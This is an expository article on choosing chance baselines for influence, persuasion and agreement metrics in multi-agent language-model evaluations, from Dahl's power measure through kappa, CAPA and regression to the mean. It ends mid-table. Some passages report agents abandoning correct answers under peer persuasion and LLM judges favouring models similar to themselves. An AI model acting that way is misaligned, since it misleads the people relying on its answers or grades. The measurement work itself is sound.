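# Choosing chance baselines for influence and persuasion metrics in agent evaluations

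## What an influence score measures and why it needs a zero

Language-model agents are programs built around a large language model, which reads a task, writes text and can act on what it has written. Developers often run several agents together, having them answer the same question, read one another's replies and answer again. An influence score measures how much one agent changed another's answers. Evaluators need this information because an agent that drops a correct answer when a peer insists is a safety problem. Also, when three agents agree because two of them copied the third, their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

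The simplest case has two agents, a sender and a receiver. The receiver gives a first answer, reads a message from the sender, which holds a different answer, and then gives a final answer. The evaluator compares that final answer with the sender's. The adoption rate is the share of initial disagreements in which the receiver ends with the sender's answer. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls this measure the "persuasion rate" and separately counts the cases in which the receiver keeps its answer and those in which it switches to a third option or gives no valid answer.

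An adoption rate by itself does not establish influence, and the reason is older than language models. In 1957 the political scientist Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power*, imagined standing on a street corner and commanding every passing driver to keep to the right. All of them do. Compliance is total and the power is nil, because the drivers would have kept right anyway. Dahl therefore defined the amount of power as a difference between two probabilities:

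M = P(response, given the act) − P(response, without the act)

Suppose a student has a 1% chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If a polite request doesn't change that chance, M is 0. If a threat to fail him raises it to 99%, M is 0.98. An M of 0 means the response is statistically independent of the act, so the response is equally likely with or without the act.

The second term in Dahl's formula is a baseline, the value a measure would take if the influence in question were absent. Evaluators often go one step further and rescale the difference into a corrected score:

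corrected score = (observed rate − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A score of 0 then means that the receiver ended with the sender's answer no more often than the baseline predicts, and 1 means that it always ended with that answer. The division adjusts for the share of questions on which the message could make a difference. If the receiver would have reached the sender's answer on 16% of the questions anyway, the message could change the outcome on only the other 84%.

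Economists have used the same form for years. *Persuasion* (DellaVigna and Gentzkow, 2009), a survey of field studies on consumers, voters, donors and investors, converts results where possible into a "persuasion rate" of this kind. (Zhao and colleagues use the same name for the raw rate, with nothing subtracted.) In one early study, a reminder card raised voter registration from 33% in a control group to 42% among those who received it, a gain of 9 points out of the 67 still available, or 13.4%. The economists' formula also divides by the share of people the message reached, since many voters never see a mailing. In most agent experiments every receiver gets the message, so that share is 1 and dividing by it changes nothing.

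### One example, four baselines

Suppose an evaluator collects 200 four-option questions on which a sender and a receiver initially disagree. After the sender's message, the receiver ends with the sender's answer on 60 of them, an adoption rate of 30%. This rate gives a different score under each of four reasonable baselines.

| Baseline | Adoptions expected in 200 | Baseline rate | Corrected score |
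|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform guessing | 50 | 25% | +0.07 |
| Re-ask control | 32 | 16% | +0.17 |
| Placebo message | 44 | 22% | +0.10 |
| Reflection control | 70 | 35% | −0.08 |

For the re-ask control, the score is (0.30 − 0.16) / (1 − 0.16), or 0.14 / 0.84. The receiver's behaviour after the message is the same in every row, and only the choice of zero differs.

A uniform-guessing baseline can be calculated without an experiment. A receiver that chose its final answer at random from four options would pick the sender's option 25% of the time. With ten options, the rate would be 10% and the corrected score would rise to +0.22, even though no sender had become more persuasive. But real receivers don't choose every option with equal probability. They mostly keep their original answer, and when they switch, they are more likely to choose some options than others.

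The re-ask control measures the baseline instead of assuming that changed answers spread evenly across the options. The evaluator shows the receiver its own first answer and asks it to confirm or revise, without giving it any new information. Suppose the receiver changes 60 answers, and 32 of them switch to the sender's option. An even spread over the three remaining options would have put only 20 there. The excess can arise because a model that hesitates between two options tends to move to its runner-up, and a sender with similar training may well have chosen that same option independently. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured a similar baseline for planted answers in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*. In 500 cases selected for likely susceptibility, GPT-4o chose a particular wrong answer 8.2% of the time when nobody had mentioned it and 63.6% of the time when a peer stated it. The corrected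 score is +0.60. Correction makes little difference here because the baseline is so low, but it determines the conclusion in the invented example.

A placebo message has the length and tone of a persuasive one but lacks its relevant content. It can still change the receiver's answer, because a reply from another agent, even an empty one, may look like an objection and prompt the receiver to reconsider more often than a bare request to confirm would. More answers change as a result, and more of them switch to the sender's option (44 in the example, against 32 for the re-ask control).

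The reflection control gives the receiver as many rounds of thought as it would have had in the discussion, but no messages. The receiver can still reach the sender's answer on 35% of questions, without ever learning what the sender thinks, if the sender is the stronger model and the questions have right answers. Suppose the two agents start out disagreeing on all 200 questions and the sender is right on 120. The receiver is then wrong on those 120, and after more thought it corrects 58 of them, each time reaching the sender's answer. On the remaining 80 questions, it switches to the sender's wrong answer 12 times. That makes 70 "adoptions" with no contact. The effect also occurs in practice, though it is smaller than in this example. Hao and colleagues found that on questions where five copies of GPT-4o disagreed, reflection without peer information raised individual accuracy from 36.9%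 to 42.2%.

None of these subtractions can separate the adoptions a message causes from those it prevents. The message produced 28 more adoptions than the re-ask control, but it could have caused 28 and prevented none, or caused 48 and prevented 20 that would otherwise have happened through drift. The corrected score of +0.17 is therefore safest as a net figure for the whole set of questions. It can be read as "the message persuaded 17% of those open to persuasion" only if the message never drives anyone away. The economists' version is also hard to interpret. *Identifying the effect of persuasion* (2023) shows that the commonly used measure does not, in general, estimate the causal rate of persuasion for any subpopulation.

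When an evaluation records a belief or a rating instead of a discrete answer, the usual measure is a signed shift, the receiver's movement divided by its initial distance from the sender. A receiver that gives a claim a 20% chance of being true, hears a sender say 80%, and ends at 35% has moved 15 points out of 60, a shift of 0.25. A negative value means that the receiver moved away from the sender. (Zhao and colleagues use a similar measure on a five-point scale, where the divisor is the distance to the end of the scale.) A shift of zero means no movement, which is different from no influence. If the same receiver would have drifted to 30% when asked again without hearing the sender, the message accounts for 5 of the 15 points.

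Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, ran 315 measurements with no peer present on each of eight small open models, because their stated beliefs moved without any social input. This drift mattered a good deal. In Llama-3.1-8B, 41.4% of updates landed outside the range between the two agents' positions, which looks like overshooting or recoil, but only 3.7% did so against the direction the model drifts without a peer.

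### Three questions with three zeros

The four scores in the table do not contradict one another, because they measure different things. It helps to separate three questions: whether the agents agree more than they would by chance, whether the receiver changed more than it would have anyway, and whether the content of this particular message caused the change.

For the agreement question, the zero is expected agreement, the level two agents would reach by chance under a stated model of chance. The crudest such model is uniform guessing. Two models with similar training will agree far above chance even if they never communicate, yet agreement is often used to measure influence. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) has agents speak for personas in a discussion that settles a group budget, and measures a persona's influence by how similar its own budget is to the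 final one. A persona with middling preferences will have a budget close to the final one even if its agent says nothing. The study's comparisons are more reliable than its similarity scores for single personas, which include any built-in closeness to the average. For example, it reports that personas had more influence when they told their agents to be verbose, and its regressions account for agents that represent the same base persona, so much of that closeness should cancel out.

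For the change question, the zero comes from a run without the sender, and the evaluator has to choose what the receiver does in that run. The re-ask control and the reflection control both describe what the receiver would have done anyway, but in the example they give +0.17 and −0.08, because reflection gives the receiver extra time to think and re-asking does not. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) uses reflection, with the same number of rounds as the debate, because debate also gives a model more computation, which might improve or alter its answers by itself. The paper reports every effect of debate as a difference from this control. Relative to reflection, debate among three copies of a model raised the rate of unanimous wrong answers by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points, depending on the model. A raw count of unanimous errors would have included those that the agents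 reach without talking.

An evaluator also can't take this zero from another experiment, because switching rates differ widely between setups. GPT-4o changed 37% of its answers on disputed exam questions in Hao and colleagues' reflection condition. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) tested newer models, including the GPT-5.6 family, on opinion questions. In two-member debates, these models switched options in only 4% to 5% of turn-to-turn comparisons, even with a peer arguing at them. An adoption rate of 10% would therefore be unremarkable in the GPT-4o setting but striking in Qian's.

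To measure the influence of a message's content, the zero has to come from a message that lacks the content under test but keeps everything else, not from silence. In an experiment by Zhao and colleagues, the receiver adopted a wrong answer 46.3% of the time when the sender (a 7-billion-parameter model called Hunyuan) argued for it. When the sender also passed on its private reasoning, the rate rose to 65.8%. The researchers then replaced the reasoning with meaningless padding of equal length, and the rate was still 62.3%, so most of the increase came with the added length. The corrected score for the reasoning is +0.36 with the plain argument as the baseline, but only +0.09 with the padded argument.

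That does not mean receivers ignore what a message says. Zhao and colleagues' padded messages still contained the sender's argument and conclusion. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) reverses the conclusion while preserving the citations of evidence and the step-by-step format, and finds that the receiver's answer follows the conclusion in the message. A smaller edit, which changed only the final answer line and one sentence, had a significant effect in four of the nine combinations tested. Evaluators therefore also need to specify what they mean by "content". The stated answer, the reasoning behind it and the amount of text could each affect the receiver separately, and a placebo message can test only the effect of the parts it omits.

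The same message can pass one of these tests and fail another. In the invented example, the sender's argument does better than an empty message of the same shape (+0.10) but worse than leaving the receiver alone to think (−0.08). An evaluator who reported either figure simply as "influence" would leave out that the sign depends on the baseline.

### A rate without a zero

The Persuasion Override Rate shows how much a missing baseline can matter. In *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Agarwal and Khanna (2025) had one agent explain the correct answer to a question neutrally while another argued forcefully for a false one. A third agent, the judge, read both in random order and picked one answer as correct. The override rate is the share of questions on which the judge picked the false answer. They tested five open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, with each model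 family playing all three roles.

The judge in this design never answers before reading the arguments, and no condition shows it the two answers without arguments. The word "override" implies that the judge would otherwise have chosen the truth, which the experiment doesn't establish. Suppose the override rate for some model were 30%. Against a coin flip between two options, the corrected score would be −0.40, and the judge would look resistant. If the same judge picked the false answer 10% of the time unaided, the score would be +0.22. If it did so 30% of the time unaided, the score would be zero, meaning the persuader had no net effect. This last case is plausible because the questions come from TruthfulQA, a benchmark whose false answers often mimic common human misconceptions, and a model may already hold some of those misconceptions.

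Agarwal and Khanna's main refinement weights each wrong choice by the judge's confidence. This does not supply a zero, and it may make the lack of one worse, because a judge that was already sure of a popular myth will be counted as a case of especially strong persuasion. Their comparison across message lengths is less affected by the missing zero, since the same questions recur at every length. Most of the models made the fewest confident errors when the limit was 90 to 120 words. But the true and false arguments grow longer together, so the comparison cannot separate the persuader's effect from that of the opposing argument. An additional run with the two answers and no arguments would have given the rate a zero.

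## Chance agreement and the dispute over kappa

Statisticians were arguing about what level of agreement should count as zero decades before anyone measured language models. Their raters were people, such as two doctors reading the same X-rays or two annotators labelling the same sentences. Some of the raters' agreement would occur even if neither of them looked at the material, and how much depends on how they would guess. Evaluators who want a chance baseline for agents usually choose from five coefficients from this work, each of which assumes a different way of guessing.

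### Five ways to guess

Suppose two raters sort the same cases into k categories. Observed agreement, Ao, is the share of cases that both put in the same category. Let pⱼ be the probability that one rater chooses category j by chance, and qⱼ the same probability for the other. If they choose independently, both land on j with probability pⱼ × qⱼ, and expected agreement is the sum over all categories:

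Ae = Σ pⱼqⱼ

The corrected score from the previous section, with agreement in place of adoption, is then

(Ao − Ae) / (1 − Ae)

Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, derive S, pi and kappa side by side. The three coefficients share a formula and the assumption that coders label items independently, and differ only in the probabilities used to calculate chance agreement.

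In Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein's S (1954), a guessing rater chooses each of the k categories equally often, so expected agreement is 1/k. In Scott's pi (1955), both raters guess from one shared distribution, which the researcher estimates by pooling their answers. Cohen's kappa (1960) uses a separate distribution for each rater. If one rater said yes to 90% of the cases and the other to 85%, the guessing raters in Cohen's model say yes at those same rates, regardless of the case.

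Klaus Krippendorff's alpha equals 1 − Do/De, where Do is the observed disagreement and De is the disagreement expected by chance. According to his guide, *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability* (2021), alpha is zero when raters can't tell the cases apart, or when they assign values drawn at random from "a collective estimate of the population of data". With two raters and unordered categories, that makes alpha almost the same as pi, except that alpha uses random pairs drawn without replacement, which matters only in small samples.

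Kilem Gwet introduced AC1 in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (2008) as a more stable alternative to pi and kappa. He assumes that raters guess on only some cases, and that their guesses are spread evenly across all categories. He estimates how often they guess from how evenly the answers are spread. If mⱼ is the average share of answers in category j, expected agreement is Σ mⱼ(1 − mⱼ) / (k − 1). This equals 1/k, the same as for S, when the answers are spread evenly, and falls from that maximum towards zero as they become concentrated in one category.

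### When 85% agreement scores 0.32 or 0.70

Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti published the standard puzzle about kappa in 1990. It compares two tables, each showing a pair of raters' yes-or-no verdicts on 100 cases. In the lopsided table, both raters say yes on 80 cases and no on 5, and they disagree on the other 15 (10 one way and 5 the other). In the balanced table, both say yes on 40 and no on 45, and they disagree on 15 (9 and 6). The raters agree on 85% of cases in both tables.

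In the lopsided table, one rater says yes to 90 cases and the other to 85. Expected agreement for kappa is 0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.78, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.78) / 0.22 = 0.32. In the balanced table, observed agreement is also 0.85 but expected agreement is 0.50, so kappa is 0.70.

| Coefficient | What a guessing rater does | Lopsided table: expected agreement | Lopsided table: score | Balanced table: expected agreement | Balanced table: score |
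|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | Picks every category equally often | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Pi | Draws from a distribution both raters share | 0.78 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Kappa | Draws from the rater's own distribution | 0.78 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Alpha | Draws from the pool of all ratings | 0.78 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| AC1 | Guesses on some cases, evenly | 0.22 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

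All five coefficients agree on the balanced table. On the lopsided one they range from 0.31 to 0.81, only because they calculate expected agreement differently. AC1's expected agreement there is 0.22 because, with two categories, it equals 1 minus pi's, so it falls as pi's rises.

Byrt, Bishop and Carlin took kappa's behaviour apart in 1993, and Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, recompute the Feinstein and Cicchetti tables with their indices. The prevalence index is the difference between the cases that both raters called yes and those that both called no, as a share of all cases. It is 0.75 in the lopsided table and −0.05 in the balanced one. The bias index is the difference between the two kinds of split, 0.05 and 0.03. A little algebra gives kappa's expected agreement in terms of the two:

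Ae = ½ (1 + prevalence² − bias²)

For the lopsided table, expected agreement is ½ (1 + 0.5625 − 0.0025), or 0.78 again. If both indices are zero, expected agreement is 0.50 and kappa equals S. Byrt and colleagues proposed this adjusted version and advised reporting the two indices beside kappa.

The minus sign in front of the bias term produces a second oddity. Shankar and Bangdiwala compare two pairs of raters who agree on 60% of cases. In the first pair, one rater says yes 60% of the time and the other 70%, and their kappa is 0.13. In the second pair, the rates are 60% and 30%, and kappa is 0.26. The pair whose rates differ more gets the higher score because those raters would agree less often by chance.

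### Should the answers themselves set the baseline?

Pi, kappa and alpha all take their model of chance from the data they are meant to correct. Robert Brennan and Dale Prediger objected to this in 1981. They argued that if nobody knows independently how the cases fall into categories, the best model of chance is a uniform distribution, which leads back to S. They would keep kappa for studies that fix in advance how many cases a rater must put in each category.

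Artstein and Poesio reply that a researcher who didn't know the distribution beforehand can still estimate it from the ratings. They also repeat Scott's 1955 objection that anyone can raise S by adding categories that nobody uses. If the lopsided table had two more answer options that nobody chose, expected agreement would drop from 0.50 to 0.25 and S would rise from 0.70 to 0.80 with the same ratings. Test writers do something similar when they add implausible wrong options to a multiple-choice question, so uniform baselines for agents have this weakness too.

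### Is dependence on prevalence a fault?

Feinstein and Cicchetti called the drop from 0.70 to 0.32 a paradox, and many applied researchers have treated it as a defect. Even a moderate imbalance between categories can produce it. In the scenarios that *High Agreement and High Prevalence* plots, the effect becomes visible once one category covers more than about 60% of cases.

But the low score reflects real disagreement about the "no" cases. In the lopsided table, both raters said no on only 5 of the 20 cases where at least one did, compared with 45 of 60 in the balanced table. This should worry a researcher who needs the raters to find the rare "no" cases, and raw agreement of 85% hides it. Cicchetti and Feinstein's remedy was to report agreement on yes and on no separately, which gives 0.91 and 0.40 for the lopsided table.

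Krippendorff's defence is similar. Raters show that they can tell cases apart only when the cases vary, so data in which nearly everything is a yes contain little evidence of reliability, however often the raters match. In a 2005 article, Werner Vach defended kappa by arguing that its dependence on prevalence does not matter. *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa* (Vach and Gerke, 2023) points out that AC1 gains its stability by giving up a fixed value for no association. When two raters' answers have no association, kappa is 0, but AC1 can be positive or negative.

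Two agents that each say yes 90% of the time, at random and independently, agree on 82% of questions. Kappa is then 0, S is 0.64 and AC1 is 0.78. Anyone who reads AC1 on the scale people use for kappa would call these agents highly reliable, even though their answers don't depend on the questions. Vach and Gerke warn against applying kappa's verbal labels to AC1.

The defenders seem right that kappa's dependence on prevalence is not a mathematical error. Kappa and related statistics measure whether raters distinguish between cases, which is harder to show when the cases hardly vary. But the critics have shown that kappa can't be compared across data sets with different prevalence as if it simply measured how often two raters match. An evaluator will run into this problem when comparing agents' kappa scores between a benchmark where 90% of the answers are "safe" and one where half are.

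### Do raters guess at all?

Kappa's correction treats raters as if they could have guessed on every case, but most raters guess only when they are stuck. Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2022) make this their main criticism in *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities*. They argue that the standard coefficients assume deliberate and maximal guessing, whereas real guessing is involuntary and depends on how hard the task is.

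The researchers tested the claim with a task whose right answers they controlled. More than 300 people judged the lengths of bars online, and the two longest bars differed by one to eight pixels. The researchers assembled 384 rating sessions of 100 pairs each from 9,950 pairs of ratings, varying the number of categories, the difficulty and how unevenly the right answers were distributed. Someone who couldn't tell the two longest bars apart would pick the wrong one half the time, so two guessers would agree on the wrong bar as often as on the right one. The researchers therefore took true chance agreement to be twice the rate of agreement on wrong answers, and counted the rest of the observed agreement as true reliability.

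| Measure | Mean score | Mean chance agreement | Variation in true reliability explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 0.56 | 0.13 | |
| Raw agreement | 0.69 | 0 (by definition) | 84% |
| AC1 | 0.60 | 0.17 | 72% |
| S | 0.56 | 0.26 | 69% |
| Kappa | 0.24 | 0.57 | 31% |

Pi and alpha behaved almost exactly like kappa. When the right answers went from evenly split to 99% in one category, average kappa fell from 0.37 to 0.04, while true reliability stayed at about 0.55. Difficulty strongly affected real guessing, with chance agreement rising from 2% on the easiest comparisons to 38% on the hardest, but none of the coefficients properly accounts for difficulty.

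This is strong evidence that kappa overstates guessing when people are trying to answer. It is weaker evidence that raw agreement or S is the better measure, partly because the true value in this experiment is observed agreement minus chance agreement, with no division by 1 − Ae. A coefficient that used the exact chance rate would come out at (0.685 − 0.13) / 0.87, or 0.64, and would be scored as 8 points too high. S overestimates chance agreement by a factor of two but still comes out at 0.56, because the division roughly offsets the overestimate. Zhao, Feng and colleagues describe such offsets themselves.

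The other reason is the definition of chance. Counting all shared wrong answers as evidence of guessing makes sense for bars that differ by a pixel, but much less sense for language models, which often give the same wrong answer because they learned the same misconception. The researchers also assembled the sessions afterwards, so the uneven distribution in a session probably did not affect how its raters guessed. But an annotator or a model that has noticed most answers are yes may well guess yes, which is the behaviour kappa is built to correct for.

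Kappa is still commonly used despite the dispute. Klein (2018), in *Implementing a general framework for assessing interrater agreement in Stata*, attributes its popularity partly to how few alternatives statistical software offers.

### Frequencies that already contain the influence

Human raters in a reliability study work separately, so they don't influence how often other raters give each answer. In an influence experiment, the receiver reads the sender's message before giving its final answer, so the message may change how often the receiver gives each answer.

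Suppose a sender and a receiver answer 100 yes-or-no questions. The sender says yes to 90. The receiver at first says yes to 50, independently of the sender's answers, and the two agree on 50 questions. The sender then argues for its answers, and the receiver switches to yes on 40 of the 45 questions where only the sender had said yes. If no other answers change, they now agree on 90 questions.

An evaluator who computes kappa from the final answers finds that both agents say yes 90% of the time, so expected agreement is 0.82 and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. If the evaluator instead takes the receiver's yes rate from its first answers, which is 50%, expected agreement is 0.90 × 0.50 + 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.50 and the corrected score is 0.80. This matches the adoption rate of 40 out of 50 initial disagreements. The sender's arguments raised expected agreement from 0.50 to 0.82,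 and computing kappa from the final answers subtracts that increase as chance.

In the extreme case, the sender's arguments lead the receiver to say yes to all 100 questions. The two then agree on 90, expected agreement is also 0.90, and kappa is zero, even though the receiver has adopted the sender's answer 45 times. Zero is right in the sense that the receiver has picked up the sender's general leaning and no longer responds to individual questions, but it is the wrong score for anyone who wants to know whether the sender changed the receiver's answers.

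*Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects into one or more (hierarchical) categories* (2025) describes a related objection from Gwet, that kappa for human raters calculates expected agreement from all the ratings when it should use only those made by chance. The problem is worse for influence, because the ratings that should be excluded are the ones the evaluator wants to measure.

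The obvious fix is to take the frequencies from answers that the receiver gave before any contact, or from a control run. This works only if the categories mean the same thing in every question, as yes and no do. In a multiple-choice test, option B on one question is unrelated to option B on another, and a test writer can shuffle the options. The frequencies of A, B, C and D then reflect only the receiver's habit of picking certain letters, regardless of content.

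### Two versions of uniform guessing

A uniform baseline avoids this circularity, because nothing the sender writes can change the number of options. But the baseline depends on whether the receiver may repeat its first answer. The 25% baseline for four-option questions assumes that it may. If the receiver must switch, only three options remain, and random guessing matches the sender's answer 33% of the time. Against that baseline, the 30% adoption rate in the previous section's invented example scores −0.05 instead of +0.07.

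Both baselines are special cases of one formula. If a receiver keeps its first answer with probability r and otherwise picks evenly among the remaining options, the chance of landing on the sender's answer is

(1 − r) / (k − 1)

The chance baseline is 1/k under free guessing (r = 1/k) and 1/(k − 1) under forced switching (r = 0). With ten options the difference is small (10% against 11%). With two options the forced-switching baseline is unusable, because a receiver that must leave its first answer always ends up with the sender's. The baseline is then 100%, and the corrected score has a denominator of zero.

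Since receivers mostly keep their answers, a realistic r is higher. If r is 0.7, the baseline for four options is 10%, and the same 30% adoption rate scores +0.22. Forced switching is still the right model for a narrower measure, the share of changed answers that went to the sender's option, because this measure excludes questions where the receiver kept its answer. If the receiver changed 75 answers and 60 of them went to the sender's option, the share is 80%, compared with a baseline of 33%. That baseline is wrong for an adoption rate over all disagreements.

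### A 50% line between unequal sides

Some evaluations contain a uniform baseline that nobody explicitly chose. In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) had three agents debate multiple-choice questions for four rounds, speaking one after another, with a majority vote at the end. Two agents were copies of a weaker model and the third was a stronger model. They looked at questions where the two sides gave different answers when working alone and the debate ended on one of those answers. They defined a side's influence as the share of these questions on which its answer won. The two shares add up to 100%, so readers may treat 50% as neutral.

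Across ten model pairs and four benchmarks, the strong side won 58.8% of these contests when it spoke last and 79.8% when it spoke first. Xu and colleagues call the difference a first-speaker bias. Only the order changes, not the models or questions, so the 21-point difference does not depend on the choice of chance baseline. Judging whether 58.8% means that the strong agent had more influence than the weak ones does require a baseline.

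The sides were far from equal. Working alone, the strong models got 62.3% of the questions right and the weak ones 41.3%. It is possible to work out roughly what share the strong side would win if the debate simply settled on the right answer whenever one side had it, and split evenly when both were wrong. Questions that both sides get right add the same amount to each side's accuracy, so the strong side's whole lead, g, comes from questions on which they disagree. If D is the share of questions in dispute, the strong side's expected share is

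½ + g / (2D)

The lead is 21.0 percentage points and about 45% of questions entered the influence analysis, which gives 73.4%. This figure is approximate because it uses averages over different benchmarks and leaves out debates that ended on a third answer. If D, the share of questions that entered the analysis, were 50%, the figure would be 71%.

Other baselines are just as easy to defend. If all three agents stuck to their solo answers, the strong model would almost never win, because the two copies of the weak model would outvote it. If the group adopted the answer of one agent drawn at random, the strong model would win a third of the time.

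| How the group settles a disagreement | Strong side's expected share | Corrected score, strong speaks last | Corrected score, strong speaks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every agent keeps its solo answer, then votes | 0% | +0.59 | +0.80 |
| One agent drawn at random decides | 33.3% | +0.38 | +0.70 |
| Coin flip between the two sides | 50% | +0.18 | +0.60 |
| The correct answer wins | 73.4% | −0.55 | +0.24 |

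The last row distinguishes winning because of being right from winning for some other reason. It still allows for influence, since agents that recognise a correct argument have been influenced by it. By that standard, a strong agent that speaks last loses disagreements it ought to win. This was still true after the researchers' most successful intervention, which was to prompt the strong agent to be less agreeable. Its share rose to 68.4%, which is well over 50% but below the last row's 73.4%.

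The study's results also allow a check of the 50% baseline for sides of equal ability. Xu and colleagues regressed influence on the gap in solo accuracy. Each extra point of accuracy gap went with 0.90 points more influence when the strong side spoke last, and about 0.5 points more when it spoke first. Extending both lines to a gap of zero implies that a single agent facing two equally capable opponents would win roughly 40% of the contests if it speaks last and 69% if it speaks first. This is an extrapolation, because the strong model was more accurate overall in each of the ten pairs, but it suggests that 50% is the wrong baseline for equally capable sides in either speaking order.

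### Correcting for accuracy

Accurate models often agree simply because both are right, so their accuracy can be used to estimate how often they would agree by chance. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure based on this idea, called chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA). If two models are each right on 90% of questions and their errors are unrelated, both will be right on 81% of questions, so they will agree on at least that many. If each is right on only 50%, both will be right on 25%.

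CAPA uses the same formula as kappa with a different guesser. An independent model, in this scheme, gives the correct option its average probability of being right and spreads the rest evenly over the wrong options. If the two models' average probabilities on the correct option are a and b, and every question has k options, expected agreement is

Ae = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) / (k − 1)

For two models with 90% accuracy on four-option questions, expected agreement is 0.81 + 0.01/3, or 0.813. If they agree on 88% of questions, they score 0.36. Two models with 50% accuracy have an expected agreement of 0.333, so they score 0.82 for the same 88% agreement. If the baseline assumed uniform guessing, both pairs would score 0.84. CAPA defines observed agreement as the probability that the two models would match if each drew an answer from its own output probabilities. An evaluator who has only final answers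 can give each chosen option a probability of 1.

Goel and colleagues prefer the formula to kappa, pi and alpha for multiple-choice tests because it doesn't need frequencies for A, B, C and D. Like Cohen's kappa, it uses a separate rate for each model. In their example, two models agree on half of a set of two-option questions. If their accuracies are 20% and 80%, expected agreement is 0.32 and the score is 0.26. If both accuracies are 50%, the score is 0. A pi-style pooled rate would give both pairs a score of 0. Teams that mix strong and weak agents need separate rates because pooling hides the difference in ability that makes their agreement surprising.

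Goel and colleagues found that models still agree more than this baseline predicts. Among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. The researchers also had nine language models judge other models' free-text answers as right or wrong without seeing the correct answer. All nine judges tended to give higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy (partial correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.65). For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

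None of these models had exchanged a message before answering, so a positive CAPA score after a discussion is no evidence of influence. Part of the score comes from assuming that wrong answers spread evenly across the wrong options, when in practice most models tend to pick the same ones.

The measure is more useful for influence when it is used to compare first and final answers. The evaluator still has to choose which accuracies to use. If a sender persuades the receiver to give a series of correct answers, the receiver's accuracy rises. This raises expected agreement, so the correction removes part of the influence, as kappa did with the yes-or-no answers. Using accuracies from the agents' first answers avoids this problem, but the result still includes any agreement the receiver would have reached by reconsidering alone, which no formula based on first answers can remove.

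## Changes that happen without any message

Receivers change some of their answers when an evaluator asks the question again without a message from a sender. Language models make these changes, called spontaneous revisions, because their answers are partly random. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. A model with a 70% chance of answering A and a 30% chance of answering C will give different answers in 42% of pairs of independent runs (2 × 0.7 × 0.3).

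How often judgements change without any message depends on the model. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) ran eight models three times on the same persuasion judgements, changing only the random seed. For seven of the models, any two runs agreed on at least 86% of judgements. For MiniMax-M2.5, agreement was as low as 71%, and all three runs matched on only 58.5% of judgements. An evaluator who treated one MiniMax-M2.5 run as "before" and another as "after" could count up to 29% of the judgements as changes of mind.

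People's answers vary too. Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), had 40 people rank fifteen art prints twice in the same session. The two rankings had an average correlation of 0.86, and nobody gave the same ranking both times. About 23% of participants reversed the order of the two prints they had first ranked seventh and ninth.

Random noise of this kind doesn't move an average, because about as many answers drift one way as the other. It becomes a problem when an evaluator uses the first answer to decide which cases to study. The selected cases then tend to move in a predictable direction, which an influence measure can easily count as persuasion.

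### Regression to the mean

The statistician Francis Galton described this effect in the 1880s. He saw it first in seeds and then in human height. He published the height data in *Regression towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature* (1886). In *Natural Inheritance* he put the average height of his population at 68¼ inches and found that sons deviated from it, on average, one-third as far as their parent did. A parent three inches above the average would have sons about one inch above it.

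This pattern appears whenever two measurements are imperfectly correlated and someone selects cases by one of them. Nothing pulls families towards the average, and the pattern also holds from sons to parents. Unusually tall sons have parents who are, on average, closer to the mean than the sons are.

For an influence experiment, the two measurements are the receiver's first and second scores. Suppose each is a stable value T plus a random error:

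X₁ = T + e₁ and X₂ = T + e₂

The errors average zero, have the same spread and are unrelated to each other and to T. Reliability, ρ, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences, Var(T) / Var(X). If the scores come from a pool with mean μ, a receiver whose first score is x has an expected stable value of

μ + ρ(x − μ)

This is exact when T and the errors follow bell-shaped distributions, and often a fair approximation otherwise. A receiver with a very high score probably has a high stable value and also an error that happened to push the score up. The second error averages zero, so the expected second score equals the expected stable value. Subtracting the first score gives the expected change:

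E[X₂ − X₁ | X₁ = x] = −(1 − ρ)(x − μ)

Suppose the pool averages 50, reliability is 0.8, and an evaluator selects receivers whose first scores average 80. Their second scores will average 50 + 0.8 × 30 = 74, so they fall 6 points without receiving any message.

The signed shift from the first section is movement divided by initial distance from the sender, so the score for the same 6-point fall depends on the sender's position. With a sender at 20, the receivers appear to have moved 6 of 60 points, a shift of 0.10. With a sender at 50, the shift is 0.20, which equals 1 − ρ because 50 is the pool's mean. With a sender at 100, the fall counts as movement away, and the shift of −0.30 could be mistaken for backfire.

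The mean in the formula is the mean of the pool the evaluator selected from, which may be far from the midpoint of the scale. If the pool averages 78, receivers selected at 80 should fall by only 0.4 points.

### False adoption of discrete answers

The same thing happens with multiple-choice answers. Suppose a receiver gives the sender's answer to a question with probability q every time it answers, and each answer is an independent draw. The receiver initially disagrees with probability 1 − q. It disagrees first and then gives the sender's answer with probability q(1 − q). Averaged over all questions, the rate of false adoption among initial disagreements is

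E[q(1 − q)] / E[1 − q]

Suppose that for half of 1,000 questions q is 0.05, and for the other half it is 0.60.

| | q = 0.05 | q = 0.60 | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
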